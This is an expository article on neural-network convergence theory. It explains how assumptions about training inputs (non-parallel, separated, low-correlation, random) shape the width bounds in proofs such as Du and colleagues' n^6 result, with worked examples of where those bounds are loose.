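# Worst-case and distributional input assumptions in neural-network convergence theory

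## What a convergence theorem promises, and for which inputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Because the error is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, gradient descent could stop where the error is still high. In practice, it often reaches the lowest possible error. In a 2016 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced a dataset's true labels with random ones, and gradient methods still reached zero training error.

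Convergence theorems give conditions under which training is guaranteed to succeed. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved one of the first for networks of finite size. They showed that if no two inputs are parallel and the network is wide enough, gradient descent from random starting weights drives the training error to zero. The required number of neurons grows at least as the sixth power of the number of examples, which is impractically large. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, need only logarithmic growth in the number of examples, but under a far stricter condition on the inputs. Much of the gap between such results comes from their different assumptions about the data.

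### The network and its training

Most of these theorems concern a network with one hidden layer. The training set has $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ (a vector of $d$ numbers) with a label $y_i$ (a single number). A network with $m$ hidden neurons computes

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

The network has width $m$, and neuron $r$ has a weight vector $w_r$ with $d$ entries and one output weight $a_r$. The activation $\sigma$ is most often the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. Proofs are usually easier for smooth activations such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, which have no corner at zero. With ReLU, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off for some input, so a proof has to control those switches.

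The loss is half the sum of squared errors,

$$L=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

and a network interpolates the data when $L=0$, that is, when it fits every label exactly. Gradient descent repeats the update $W\leftarrow W-\eta\nabla L(W)$, where $W$ collects the trainable weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, $dW/dt=-\nabla L(W)$. It is easier to analyse, and authors often prove a result for the flow first and then repair the argument for real steps.

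Du and colleagues draw each initial $w_r$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, set each $a_r$ to $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip, and in their main theorem train only the $w_r$. Training these hidden weights is the hard part of the problem. If they were frozen and only the output weights were trained, the problem would be ordinary least squares, which is convex. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) shows that in that case a width of order $n$, up to logarithms and a factor depending on the data, is enough to interpolate.

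Counting parameters gives a lower limit on the width. Interpolation imposes $n$ equations, one per label, and the hidden layer has $md$ weights to satisfy them. If $md<n$, the label vectors that the network can produce fill zero volume in $n$-dimensional space, so for almost every choice of labels, no training method can succeed. The limit is therefore $md\approx n$, or 100 neurons for 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions. (Training the output weights as well raises the count to $m(d+1)$, which changes little.) *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) comes close to this limit, proving that $4\lceil n/d\rceil$ ReLU neurons, here 400, can fit any labels if the inputs are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. The proof constructs the weights by hand, so it shows only that such a network exists. In small experiments,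 gradient descent also gets close to the limit. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained networks on 100 random points from a sphere with random labels, varying $m$ and $d$ up to 25, and the boundary of the region where training succeeded closely followed the curve $md=n$.

The limit has exceptions. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a fixed number of neurons with a saw-toothed activation can fit generic data to any fixed accuracy, so its lower bound, $md$ of roughly order $n$, requires limits on the size of the weights and a margin in the fit. Deep networks are another exception. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that they can memorize $n$ points with about $\sqrt n$ parameters when the labels are classes rather than arbitrary real numbers. According to *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024),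 this saving is possible only when the points are separated by a minimum distance; for arbitrary distinct points, a network needs at least $(n-1)/2$ parameters. Assumptions about inputs therefore affect how large a network must be, even before training is considered.

### Three outcomes that all go by the name of convergence

The weakest outcome is reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops moving, whatever the loss. For example, a single ReLU neuron trained on one input with $w\cdot x<0$ has zero output and zero gradient, so the loss stays at $y^2/2$. Larger networks get stuck in less obvious ways. Dana and colleagues trained small networks on random inputs in 100 dimensions and found that the loss nearly always reached zero with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. Gradient descent does not find interpolating weights well past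 that point even though they still exist, at least for wider networks, since the number of examples a network can fit grows in proportion to $md$ while the observed threshold grows more slowly with $m$.

Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves a theorem of the stationary kind for a very broad family of networks, including transformers. For almost every starting point, gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, meaning a region where the gradient is small. Wang also shows that, outside a negligible set of weights, every stationary point has zero loss, which sounds as if it closes the gap. It does so only at the point itself. The argument rests on an inequality of the form

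$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{2\mu}{n}\,L,$$

with the loss here averaged over the examples and $\mu$ a positive number that depends on the data and the current weights. A gradient of size $g$ therefore only forces the loss below $ng^2/(2\mu)$, and $\mu$ may shrink as training goes on. If $\mu$ is tiny, a small gradient is compatible with a large loss.

Reaching zero training loss is the stronger outcome, and the one that most of the theory is about. Du and colleagues prove that after $k$ steps

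$$\sum_{i}\bigl(f_k(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\ \le\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Bigr)^{k}\sum_{i}\bigl(f_0(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a positive number computed from the inputs. The error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step (optimization papers call this a linear rate, although the curve is exponential). The width does not depend on how small an error one wants. In an earlier theorem by Li and Liang it did: the width had to grow as the target accuracy tightened, so no finite network was ever guaranteed to reach zero.

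The third outcome, recovering a target function, concerns new inputs, which the first two do not cover. The labels are planted, meaning that a hidden function $f^*$ produces them, $y_i=f^*(x_i)$, and training succeeds if the network agrees with $f^*$ everywhere, or at least on fresh inputs. Zero training loss does not guarantee this. Suppose the target is $\sigma(x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, and the only training input is $(1,0)$, with label 1. The function $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$ fits this input perfectly, but at $(0,1)$ it gives 1 and the target gives 0. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) proves a recovery theorem and tracks both the training loss and the loss on inputs from outside the training distribution. In its experiments, the training loss falls roughly as $1/T$ after $T$ steps, while the loss on outside inputs falls more slowly, roughly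 as $1/\sqrt T$.

Zero-loss theorems usually allow arbitrary labels, with at most a bound on their size. This fits the random-label experiments, where there is no target to recover. Planted labels, by contrast, make proofs easier because they guarantee that a perfect fit exists (provided that the network is large enough to contain the target) and carry information about where it is.

### Where the chance of failure lies

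Every theorem with random starting weights allows some chance of failure, since the draw may be unlucky. What else is random depends on the theorem. Write $C$ for a condition on datasets and $\varepsilon$ for the allowed failure probability. A worst-case guarantee has the form

$$\text{for every dataset satisfying } C:\qquad \Pr_{W(0)}\bigl[L\to 0\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

once $m$ exceeds a bound that may depend on the dataset. The data come first, chosen by nature or by an enemy, and the only dice are the ones thrown for the initial weights $W(0)$. In a distributional guarantee the inputs $X$ come from a stated random law, and the probability covers both draws:

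$$\Pr_{X,\,W(0)}\bigl[L\to 0\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon.$$

If a run fails under a worst-case guarantee, one can start again with fresh weights, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability at most $\varepsilon^k$. Restarting may not help under a distributional guarantee. A 1% joint failure chance over datasets and starting points could mean a 1% chance on every dataset, or it could mean that every starting point fails on 1% of datasets. Averaging implies only that at most one dataset in ten can have a failure chance of 10% or more, and one cannot tell from the guarantee which datasets those are.

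Convergence theorems also differ in when the labels are chosen. Du and colleagues fix the labels along with the inputs, before drawing the starting weights. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, draws the inputs and starting weights first, then lets an adversary who has seen both choose the labels, subject to a bound on their size and a negligible set of exceptions. So a theorem can be distributional in its inputs and close to worst-case in its labels, and the phrase "random data" in a paper's summary leaves unclear how the labels are chosen.

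A worst-case guarantee is easy to convert into a distributional one. If random inputs satisfy $C$ except with probability $\varepsilon'$, the combined failure probability is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$. Dana and colleagues prove their main theorem for fixed data, then extend it to random data in a corollary. The reverse step fails in general, because a statement that holds for most datasets may not hold for a particular one. It can work if the proof has separate probabilistic and deterministic parts. Razborov first lists the properties that random inputs and weights have with overwhelming probability, then argues deterministically from those properties alone. Anyone with a real dataset could in principle test it against the listed properties that concern data. Razborov suggests that such a list might help in discussing how practical data differ from synthetic data.

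Gaussian initial weights and Gaussian inputs are easily confused, but whoever trains the network chooses the initial weights, while Gaussian inputs are an assumption about the data. For a fixed input $x$ of length 1 and a standard Gaussian weight vector $w$, the response $w\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian, but the responses to two such inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ have correlation exactly $x_i\cdot x_j$. If the inputs are nearly the same, every neuron responds to them in nearly the same way, and adding more random neurons doesn't separate them. When the inputs themselves are independent, uniformly random unit vectors in high dimension $d$, they are typically close to orthogonal, with $x_i\cdot x_j$ of order $1/\sqrt d$.

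### Why no theorem covers every dataset

Suppose two inputs are identical and their labels are not. The network gives both the same output, call it $u$, and the loss on the pair is

$$\tfrac12(u-y_1)^2+\tfrac12(u-y_2)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac14(y_1-y_2)^2.$$

If two identical inputs have labels 0 and 1, the loss cannot fall below one quarter, whatever the network's width or training method. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require some diversity in the data for this reason. A theorem that guarantees zero loss for arbitrary labels must exclude such datasets, so even a worst-case guarantee needs a condition on the inputs.

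Removing duplicate inputs does not guarantee that the network defined above can fit every set of labels, because it has no bias terms (constants added inside each neuron). With ReLU, $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for every $c>0$, so if the network gives 1 at $(1,0)$, it must give 2 at $(2,0)$. Opposite inputs also restrict the labels it can fit. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ for ReLU (and for softplus), the difference $f(x)-f(-x)$ is always a linear function of $x$. In two dimensions, consider the inputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ together with their three opposites. The labels on the first two pairs determine the linear function, which then determines the difference between the outputs on the third pair. The network cannot fit labels with any other difference there, although all six inputs are distinct, of unit length and well spread around the circle. This is a good reason to treat $x$ and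 $-x$ as too close together, although up to $d$ opposite pairs can be harmless. Dana and colleagues note that their method can handle $2d$ inputs made of an orthogonal basis and its negatives.

### The input assumptions and how they relate

Three of the standard assumptions are properties of a dataset, which one can check on the data at hand. For inputs of unit length (and, for the strongest, more than one example) they form a chain:

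$$\text{low-correlation}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{separated}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{non-parallel}.$$

The weakest assumption is that the inputs are non-parallel, meaning that no input is a multiple of another. Du and colleagues show that this makes their $\lambda_0$ positive, and they remark that most real datasets satisfy it. Their theorem gives a sufficient width for each non-parallel dataset, but this width grows without limit as two inputs approach each other, so no single width from the theorem is sufficient for all non-parallel datasets of a given size.

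Separation puts a number on the distance. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, call unit-length inputs $\delta$-separated if

$$\min\bigl(\|x_i-x_j\|,\ \|x_i+x_j\|\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta\qquad\text{for all } i\ne j.$$

The second term in the minimum is the "up to sign" part. Because $\|x_i\pm x_j\|^2=2\pm2\,x_i\cdot x_j$, the condition is equivalent to $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le 1-\delta^2/2$. The largest possible $\delta$ is $\sqrt2$, which requires orthogonal inputs. Any finite dataset of non-parallel unit vectors is separated for some $\delta>0$, but that $\delta$ may be very small. For example, two unit vectors at an angle of 0.001 radians are not parallel, but the distance between them is only about a hundredth of what $\delta=0.1$ requires.

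Separation looks at one pair at a time, so it cannot detect many inputs leaning the same way. Take 100 unit vectors with correlation $\tfrac12$ between every two of them, for instance $x_i=(e_0+e_i)/\sqrt2$, where $e_0,\dots,e_{100}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Every pair is a full distance of 1 apart, which is excellent separation, yet all hundred share the direction $e_0$. Well-dispersed inputs are those for which this does not happen, and different theorems measure it differently. The strictest version is the low-correlation condition of Dana and colleagues. Let $E$ be the $n\times n$ matrix whose off-diagonal entries are the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$ and whose diagonal is zero. For inputs of unit length they require

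$$\|E\|\ <\ \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\min_i|y_i|}{\max_i|y_i|},$$

where $\|E\|$ is the spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a unit vector. In the example $\|E\|=49.5$, against an allowance of at most 0.1. Going the other way, the condition forces every single correlation below $1/\sqrt n$, which for 100 inputs means a separation of more than 1.34. It also makes the inputs linearly independent, so it can only hold when $n\le d$. And the labels appear in it: one label very close to zero, next to others of ordinary size, tightens the requirement on all the inputs.

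Generic inputs fall outside the chain. A generic theorem holds for all datasets except a set of measure zero, meaning zero volume in the $nd$-dimensional space of all datasets. Equivalently, it holds with probability one whenever the inputs have a joint probability density. Wang assumes such a density but does not require the inputs to be independent or identically distributed. In two or more dimensions, generic inputs are never parallel, but they can be arbitrarily close together, so genericity gives no particular $\delta$. Separated inputs need not be generic either. Points spaced evenly along a half-circle centered at the origin in three-dimensional space are separated, but they all lie in one plane through the origin, which happens with probability zero for three or more inputs with a joint density. The measure-zero exception is mostly harmless, but taken literally it can be large, since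 it can include all images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, which form a finite set.

The remaining assumptions concern the law that produces the inputs. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montúfar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use a broad one. The inputs are independent draws with typical length of order $\sqrt d$ and a comparable spread around their mean, and for every function $g$ that changes by at most one unit when its argument moves by one unit,

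$$\Pr\bigl[\,|g(x)-\mathbb E\,g(x)|>t\,\bigr]\ \le\ 2e^{-ct^2},$$

with a constant $c$ that does not depend on the dimension. In words, no such function of an input strays far from its average. These are concentrated inputs. Standard Gaussian inputs qualify, and so do inputs uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. The Gaussian and the uniform-sphere laws are almost interchangeable, since a standard Gaussian vector rescaled to a fixed length is exactly uniform on the sphere. The converse fails: a uniform draw from a cube is concentrated and follows neither law. The coordinates need not be independent, and the output of an image generator fed with Gaussian noise can qualify too, as long as the generator does not stretch distances too much.

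An assumption about the input distribution guarantees a property of the dataset only with high probability, and how high depends on the dimension. For $n$ uniform points on the unit sphere, the closest pair is typically at a distance of order $n^{-2/(d-1)}$. Karhadkar and colleagues use this scaling to turn their fixed-data theorem into one about random data. Ignoring constants, the closest pair among 10,000 points is about 0.0001 apart in three dimensions and about 0.8 apart in 101 dimensions, so the uniform distribution typically keeps inputs well separated only in the higher dimension.

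Random inputs can fail the low-correlation condition even in high dimension. For 1,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions, rescaled to unit length, a typical pair has a correlation of only about 0.03. But the half a million pairs together give $\|E\|$ a value near 3, roughly a hundred times the limit of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$. For random inputs to meet the condition, the dimension has to grow as the square of the number of examples.

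## How the inputs enter the required width

The 2018 theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees zero training loss once the width is of order

$$\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\varepsilon^3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the failure probability over the starting weights and $\lambda_0$ is a number that depends only on the inputs. Many later theorems keep the structure of this proof and tighten single steps. The central idea is to follow the network's $n$ predictions on the training inputs, and to largely ignore the individual weights. Inputs affect the resulting width in two ways. One is visible in the formula, as $\lambda_0$. The other is hidden in inequalities that hold for every dataset but are very loose on most of them.

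The setting is the ReLU network defined above, with unit-norm inputs, bounded labels, and only the hidden weights trained. The argument is simplest for gradient flow.

### An equation for the predictions

Let $u_i(t)$ be the prediction on $x_i$ at time $t$, and call a neuron active on $x_i$ when $w_r\cdot x_i\ge 0$. The gradient of $u_i$ with respect to $w_r$ is $a_rx_i/\sqrt m$ if neuron $r$ is active on $x_i$, and zero otherwise. The chain rule then gives

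$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=\sum_{j=1}^n H_{ij}(t)\,\bigl(y_j-u_j(t)\bigr),$$

$$H_{ij}(t)=(x_i\cdot x_j)\times\bigl(\text{fraction of neurons active on both }x_i\text{ and }x_j\bigr).$$

The entry $H_{ij}$ of the $n\times n$ kernel matrix $H(t)$ measures how strongly an error on example $j$ moves the prediction on example $i$. The inputs are fixed, so $H(t)$ can change only when some neuron switches on or off for some input.

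The squared error obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-u\|^2=-2\,(y-u)^{\top}H(t)\,(y-u)\ \le\ -2\,\lambda_{\min}(H(t))\,\|y-u\|^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ denotes the smallest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$ for the whole of training, the squared error falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$. The rest of the proof keeps it there.

### The kernel matrix at the start of training

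As the width grows, the fraction of active neurons in each entry of $H(0)$ approaches a probability. If two inputs are at angle $\theta_{ij}$, a random Gaussian neuron is active on both with probability $(\pi-\theta_{ij})/(2\pi)$. The infinite-width kernel matrix therefore has entries

$$H^\infty_{ij}=\frac{\cos\theta_{ij}\,(\pi-\theta_{ij})}{2\pi},$$

and $\lambda_0$ is its smallest eigenvalue. Neither the labels nor the weights appear in it. The diagonal entries are all $\tfrac12$, so the eigenvalues average $\tfrac12$ and $\lambda_0$ can never exceed $\tfrac12$. Orthogonal inputs reach this maximum.

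At finite width, each entry of $H(0)$ is an average over $m$ independent neurons. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, puts all $n^2$ entries within about $\sqrt{\log(n/\varepsilon)/m}$ of their limits at once. Du and colleagues then bound the spectral norm of $H(0)-H^\infty$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This gives

$$\|H(0)-H^\infty\|\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_0}{4}\qquad\text{once}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{C\,n^2\log(n/\varepsilon)}{\lambda_0^2},$$

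with $C$ a constant, and so $\lambda_{\min}(H(0))\ge\tfrac34\lambda_0$.

Besides using $\lambda_0$, this step makes two worst-case bounds. It bounds every $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ by 1, although the matrix entries barely fluctuate when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. It also bounds the spectral norm by the Frobenius norm, which can be $\sqrt n$ times as large. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, avoid the second bound by applying a matrix concentration inequality. Their result depends on how large the norm of a single neuron's matrix can be. This norm is at most $\|X\|^2$, where $\|X\|$ is the spectral norm of the data, and for unit-length inputs $\|X\|^2$ can be anywhere between 1 and $n$.

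### How far the weights move

Under gradient flow, neuron $r$ moves at speed

$$\Bigl\|\frac{dw_r}{dt}\Bigr\|=\frac1{\sqrt m}\,\Bigl\|\sum_{i:\ r\text{ active on }x_i}(y_i-u_i)\,x_i\Bigr\|\ \le\ \frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-u_i|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac nm}\;\|y-u(t)\|.$$

If the error has been shrinking like $e^{-\lambda_0t/2}$, integrating this over all time shows that no neuron travels further than

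$$D=\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

(Du and colleagues omit the factor of 2, an error that affects only the constants.) The bound depends on $\sqrt m$ because each neuron's weights need to move less when the network has more neurons. It depends on $\lambda_0$ because a smaller $\lambda_0$ means slower training, which gives the weights more time to drift.

The first inequality in the speed bound is the triangle inequality, which allows for the worst case, where all $n$ examples push the neuron in the same direction. The sharper bound is $\|X\|\,\|y-u\|/\sqrt m$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for orthonormal inputs. For some other datasets the gain is small. The earlier example of 100 unit vectors with pairwise correlation $\tfrac12$ has $\|X\|\approx7.1$, compared with $\sqrt n=10$.

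A large $\lambda_0$ rules out near-duplicate inputs, but the inputs can still all share a direction, as they do in that dataset. Every off-diagonal entry of its $H^\infty$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$, so $\lambda_0=\tfrac12-\tfrac16=\tfrac13$, which is close to the maximum.

### How many neurons switch

Suppose every neuron's weights stay within a distance $R$ of their starting point. Because $x_i$ has length 1, $w_r\cdot x_i$ then changes by at most $R$, so neuron $r$ can switch between active and inactive on $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|\le R$. Since $w_r(0)\cdot x_i$ is a standard Gaussian, this has probability at most $2R/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.8R$. This bound depends on the inputs only through their length. Du and colleagues remark that lengths between two positive constants would also suffice, though the required width would then depend on the ratio of the constants.

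An entry $H_{ij}$ changes only through neurons that switch on $x_i$ or on $x_j$, so its expected change is at most $1.6R$. Adding up all $n^2$ entries gives $1.6\,n^2R$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds $1/\varepsilon$ times its mean with probability at most $\varepsilon$) turns this into

$$\|H(t)-H(0)\|\ \le\ \frac{1.6\,n^2R}{\varepsilon}.$$

The right-hand side equals $\lambda_0/4$ when $R=\varepsilon\lambda_0/(6.4\,n^2)$. For that $R$, the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ is still at least $\lambda_0/2$.

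This is the loosest step in the proof. It bounds the spectral norm by the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which can be much larger. If all $n^2$ entries change by the same amount $c$, the sum is $n^2c$ and the norm is $nc$. The step also relies on Markov's inequality, which does not use the independence of the neurons. These two losses occur for any inputs, but a third depends on the data. The proof again replaces $|x_i\cdot x_j|$ with 1, even though the off-diagonal entries cannot change when the inputs are orthogonal.

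### Closing the loop

The error shrinks if the kernel matrix is stable, the kernel matrix is stable if the weights stay close to their start, and the weights stay close if the error shrinks. Du and colleagues avoid this circularity with a proof by contradiction. Suppose that $D<R$ and that some neuron moves a distance $R$ from its start, and let $t^*$ be the first time this happens. Up to $t^*$ every neuron has stayed within $R$, so the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix has stayed above $\lambda_0/2$, the error has shrunk exponentially, and no neuron has moved further than $D$. Since $D<R$, no neuron can have reached $R$ at $t^*$.

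It remains to make the width large enough for $D<R$:

$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,\|y-u(0)\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}<\frac{\varepsilon\lambda_0}{6.4\,n^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m>\frac{164\,n^5\,\|y-u(0)\|^2}{\lambda_0^4\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Each starting prediction is random and of order $1$, so the expected squared error at the start is of order $n$. A second use of Markov's inequality bounds the squared error itself by order $n/\varepsilon$. Substituting this bound gives a required width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\varepsilon^3)$.

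Four of the six powers of $n$ in the required width come from adding up $n^2$ matrix entries, one from the triangle inequality, and one from the size of the initial error. Two powers of $1/\lambda_0$ come from the duration of training, and two from the limit on how much the kernel matrix may change.

With labels of $\pm1$, the constant in front is about 250. For 1,000 inputs, the best possible $\lambda_0$ of $\tfrac12$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ for each random step, the bound is about $4\times10^{24}$ neurons.

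Gradient descent takes finite steps, and a neuron may switch in the middle of one. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the neurons that start too far from the boundary to switch from those that might, and treat the second group as a small disturbance. The required width keeps the same order, but the step size must be at most of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, so the number of steps to reach a given loss grows as $n^2/\lambda_0^2$. The $n^2$ reflects another worst case, because the proof allows the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to be as big as $n$, although it is at most 1 for orthonormal inputs.

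### The lazy regime

In the example with 1,000 inputs, $R$ is about $8\times10^{-9}$. A starting weight vector in 1,000 dimensions has length around 32, so the proof covers only training runs in which no neuron's weight vector moves by more than a few ten-billionths of its starting length. This is the lazy regime, in which the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. In a ReLU network, each prediction is exactly a linear function of the hidden weights as long as no neuron switches on or off.

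Du and colleagues tested for this behaviour on 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with Gaussian labels. As they widened the network, the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched, and the largest distance any neuron moved shrank. These results support the mechanism, but they are not evidence that the width has to be anywhere near the bound.

Many convergence proofs still keep the weights near their initial values. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) describe this as a common limitation. They add noise to the training of networks with smooth, bounded activations and use the noise to control the kernel matrix while the weights move further from those values.

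### How much of the bound is slack

Orthonormal inputs make the data-dependent losses easy to see. Every off-diagonal entry of $H(t)$ contains the factor $x_i\cdot x_j=0$, so the kernel matrix is diagonal at all times, its spectral norm is its largest entry, and $\lambda_0=\tfrac12$. If we rerun the proof using Hoeffding's inequality instead of Markov's to bound the number of switches, we get the right-hand column below (constants omitted).

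| Quantity | Any inputs of length 1 | Orthonormal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Width at which $H(0)$ is close to $H^\infty$ | $n^2\log(n/\varepsilon)/\lambda_0^2$ | $\log(n/\varepsilon)$ |
| Distance $R$ a neuron may safely move | $\varepsilon\lambda_0/n^2$ | a constant |
| Distance $D$ a neuron does move, at most | $\sqrt n\,\Vert y-u(0)\Vert/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$ | $\Vert y-u(0)\Vert/\sqrt m$ |
| Resulting width | $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\varepsilon^3)$ | $n/\varepsilon$ |

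The same argument then gives $n$ in place of $n^6$. Part of this difference arises because the $n^6$ bound was loose for every dataset, and only the rest is due to the inputs. Song and Yang showed this in 2019 by reaching a width of order $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, up to logarithms, with no new assumption. They bound the Frobenius norm of the change in $H$ directly and use Bernstein's inequality, which takes advantage of the independence of the neurons. The safe distance $R$ grows to order $\lambda_0/n$, and the failure probability enters only through a logarithm. For inputs with small correlations, they reach an even smaller width.

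In *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) reduced the required width to order $n^2/\lambda_0^2$, up to logarithms, again for arbitrary inputs with $\lambda_0>0$. They initialize the neurons in pairs with identical weight vectors and opposite output signs, which makes the initial prediction exactly zero. They can then drop the factor $1/\sqrt m$ from the network without making the initial error large. As a result, each neuron has to move a distance of order $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

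### Two inputs at a small angle

The smallest interesting dataset has two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$. Its infinite-width kernel matrix has $\tfrac12$ on the diagonal and $\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$ off it. For angles up to a right angle, the smallest eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_0=\frac12-\frac{\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)}{2\pi}.$$

The number of examples is fixed, so comparing angles isolates the effect of the inputs on the width bound.

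| Angle (radians) | $\lambda_0$ | Growth of a $1/\lambda_0^4$ bound | Growth of a $1/\lambda_0^2$ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | $5.5\times10^5$ | 740 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | $9\times10^9$ | 96,000 |

With the constant of 250 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the 2018 bound for two orthogonal inputs is about $2.5\times10^8$ neurons. If the angle between the inputs is 0.01, the bound is about $2\times10^{18}$.

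Rearranging the formula shows where the small eigenvalue comes from:

$$\lambda_0=\frac12\left[\frac{\theta}{\pi}\cdot1+\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\cdot\|x_1-x_2\|^2\right].$$

A fraction $\theta/\pi$ of random neurons is active on exactly one of the two inputs, and these neurons can change one prediction without changing the other. A fraction $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$ is active on both, and these can separate the predictions only through the small difference $x_1-x_2$. For small angles, the first group contributes most of $\lambda_0$, which is approximately $\theta/(2\pi)$. At an angle of 0.01, on average only one neuron in 314 belongs to that group. This is a reason to want more width when inputs are close, but it suggests a required width that grows like $1/\theta$, while the theorem's bound grows like $1/\theta^4$.

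Whether the small eigenvalue slows training depends on the labels. Its eigenvector, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, corresponds to the difference between the two errors. The other eigenvalue, which is nearly 1, governs their sum. For a very wide network that starts from zero output, at an angle of 0.01, labels $(1,1)$ put all of the error into the sum, which shrinks a hundredfold by time 4.6. Labels $(1,-1)$ put all of it into the difference, which takes until about time 2,850 to shrink as much. The theorem covers every set of labels, so it must use the slower rate.

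Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove more generally that, with small starting weights and a large enough width, the loss after $k$ steps is close to $\tfrac12\|(I-\eta H^\infty)^k y\|^2$. Training therefore fits the component of the label vector along each eigenvector of $H^\infty$ at a rate set by its eigenvalue. On pairs of classes from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR, they found that true labels lie much more along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than random labels do, and that training on true labels is faster.

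If the angle is obtuse, however, the two inputs rarely activate the same neuron, and $\lambda_0$ never drops below about 0.41. It returns to $\tfrac12$ for exactly opposite inputs because, apart from ties, no neuron is active on both. One opposite pair is therefore harmless, even though the theorem's assumption excludes it. But $\lambda_0$ is exactly zero for the three opposite pairs in the plane described earlier, whose labels the network cannot always fit.

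### Positive, but with no lower limit

Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ whenever no two inputs are parallel. For any coefficients $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

$$c^{\top}H^\infty c=\mathbb E_w\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,x_i\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x_i\ge0\}\Bigr\|^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\lambda_0$ were zero, some non-zero choice of coefficients would make the sum vanish for almost every $w$. Now consider how the sum varies with $w$. Its $i$-th term jumps by $c_ix_i$ as $w$ crosses the hyperplane $w\cdot x_i=0$ and is constant elsewhere. Non-parallel inputs have different hyperplanes, so the $i$-th hyperplane contains a point that lies on none of the others. Close enough to that point, only the $i$-th term jumps. A sum that is zero on both sides cannot jump, so $c_i=0$. The same holds for every $i$, which contradicts the choice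 of coefficients.

The "close enough" step establishes that $\lambda_0$ is positive but gives no lower bound on its size. When two inputs are nearly parallel, their hyperplanes nearly coincide, and the region in which only one term jumps is a thin wedge. The proof uses the wedge's existence but not its thickness. No proof could give a positive lower bound from the assumption that no two inputs are parallel alone, because $\lambda_0$ varies continuously with the inputs and equals zero when two of them coincide. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) still assumes $\lambda_0>0$ in its computer-checked version of the convergence proof for tanh networks.

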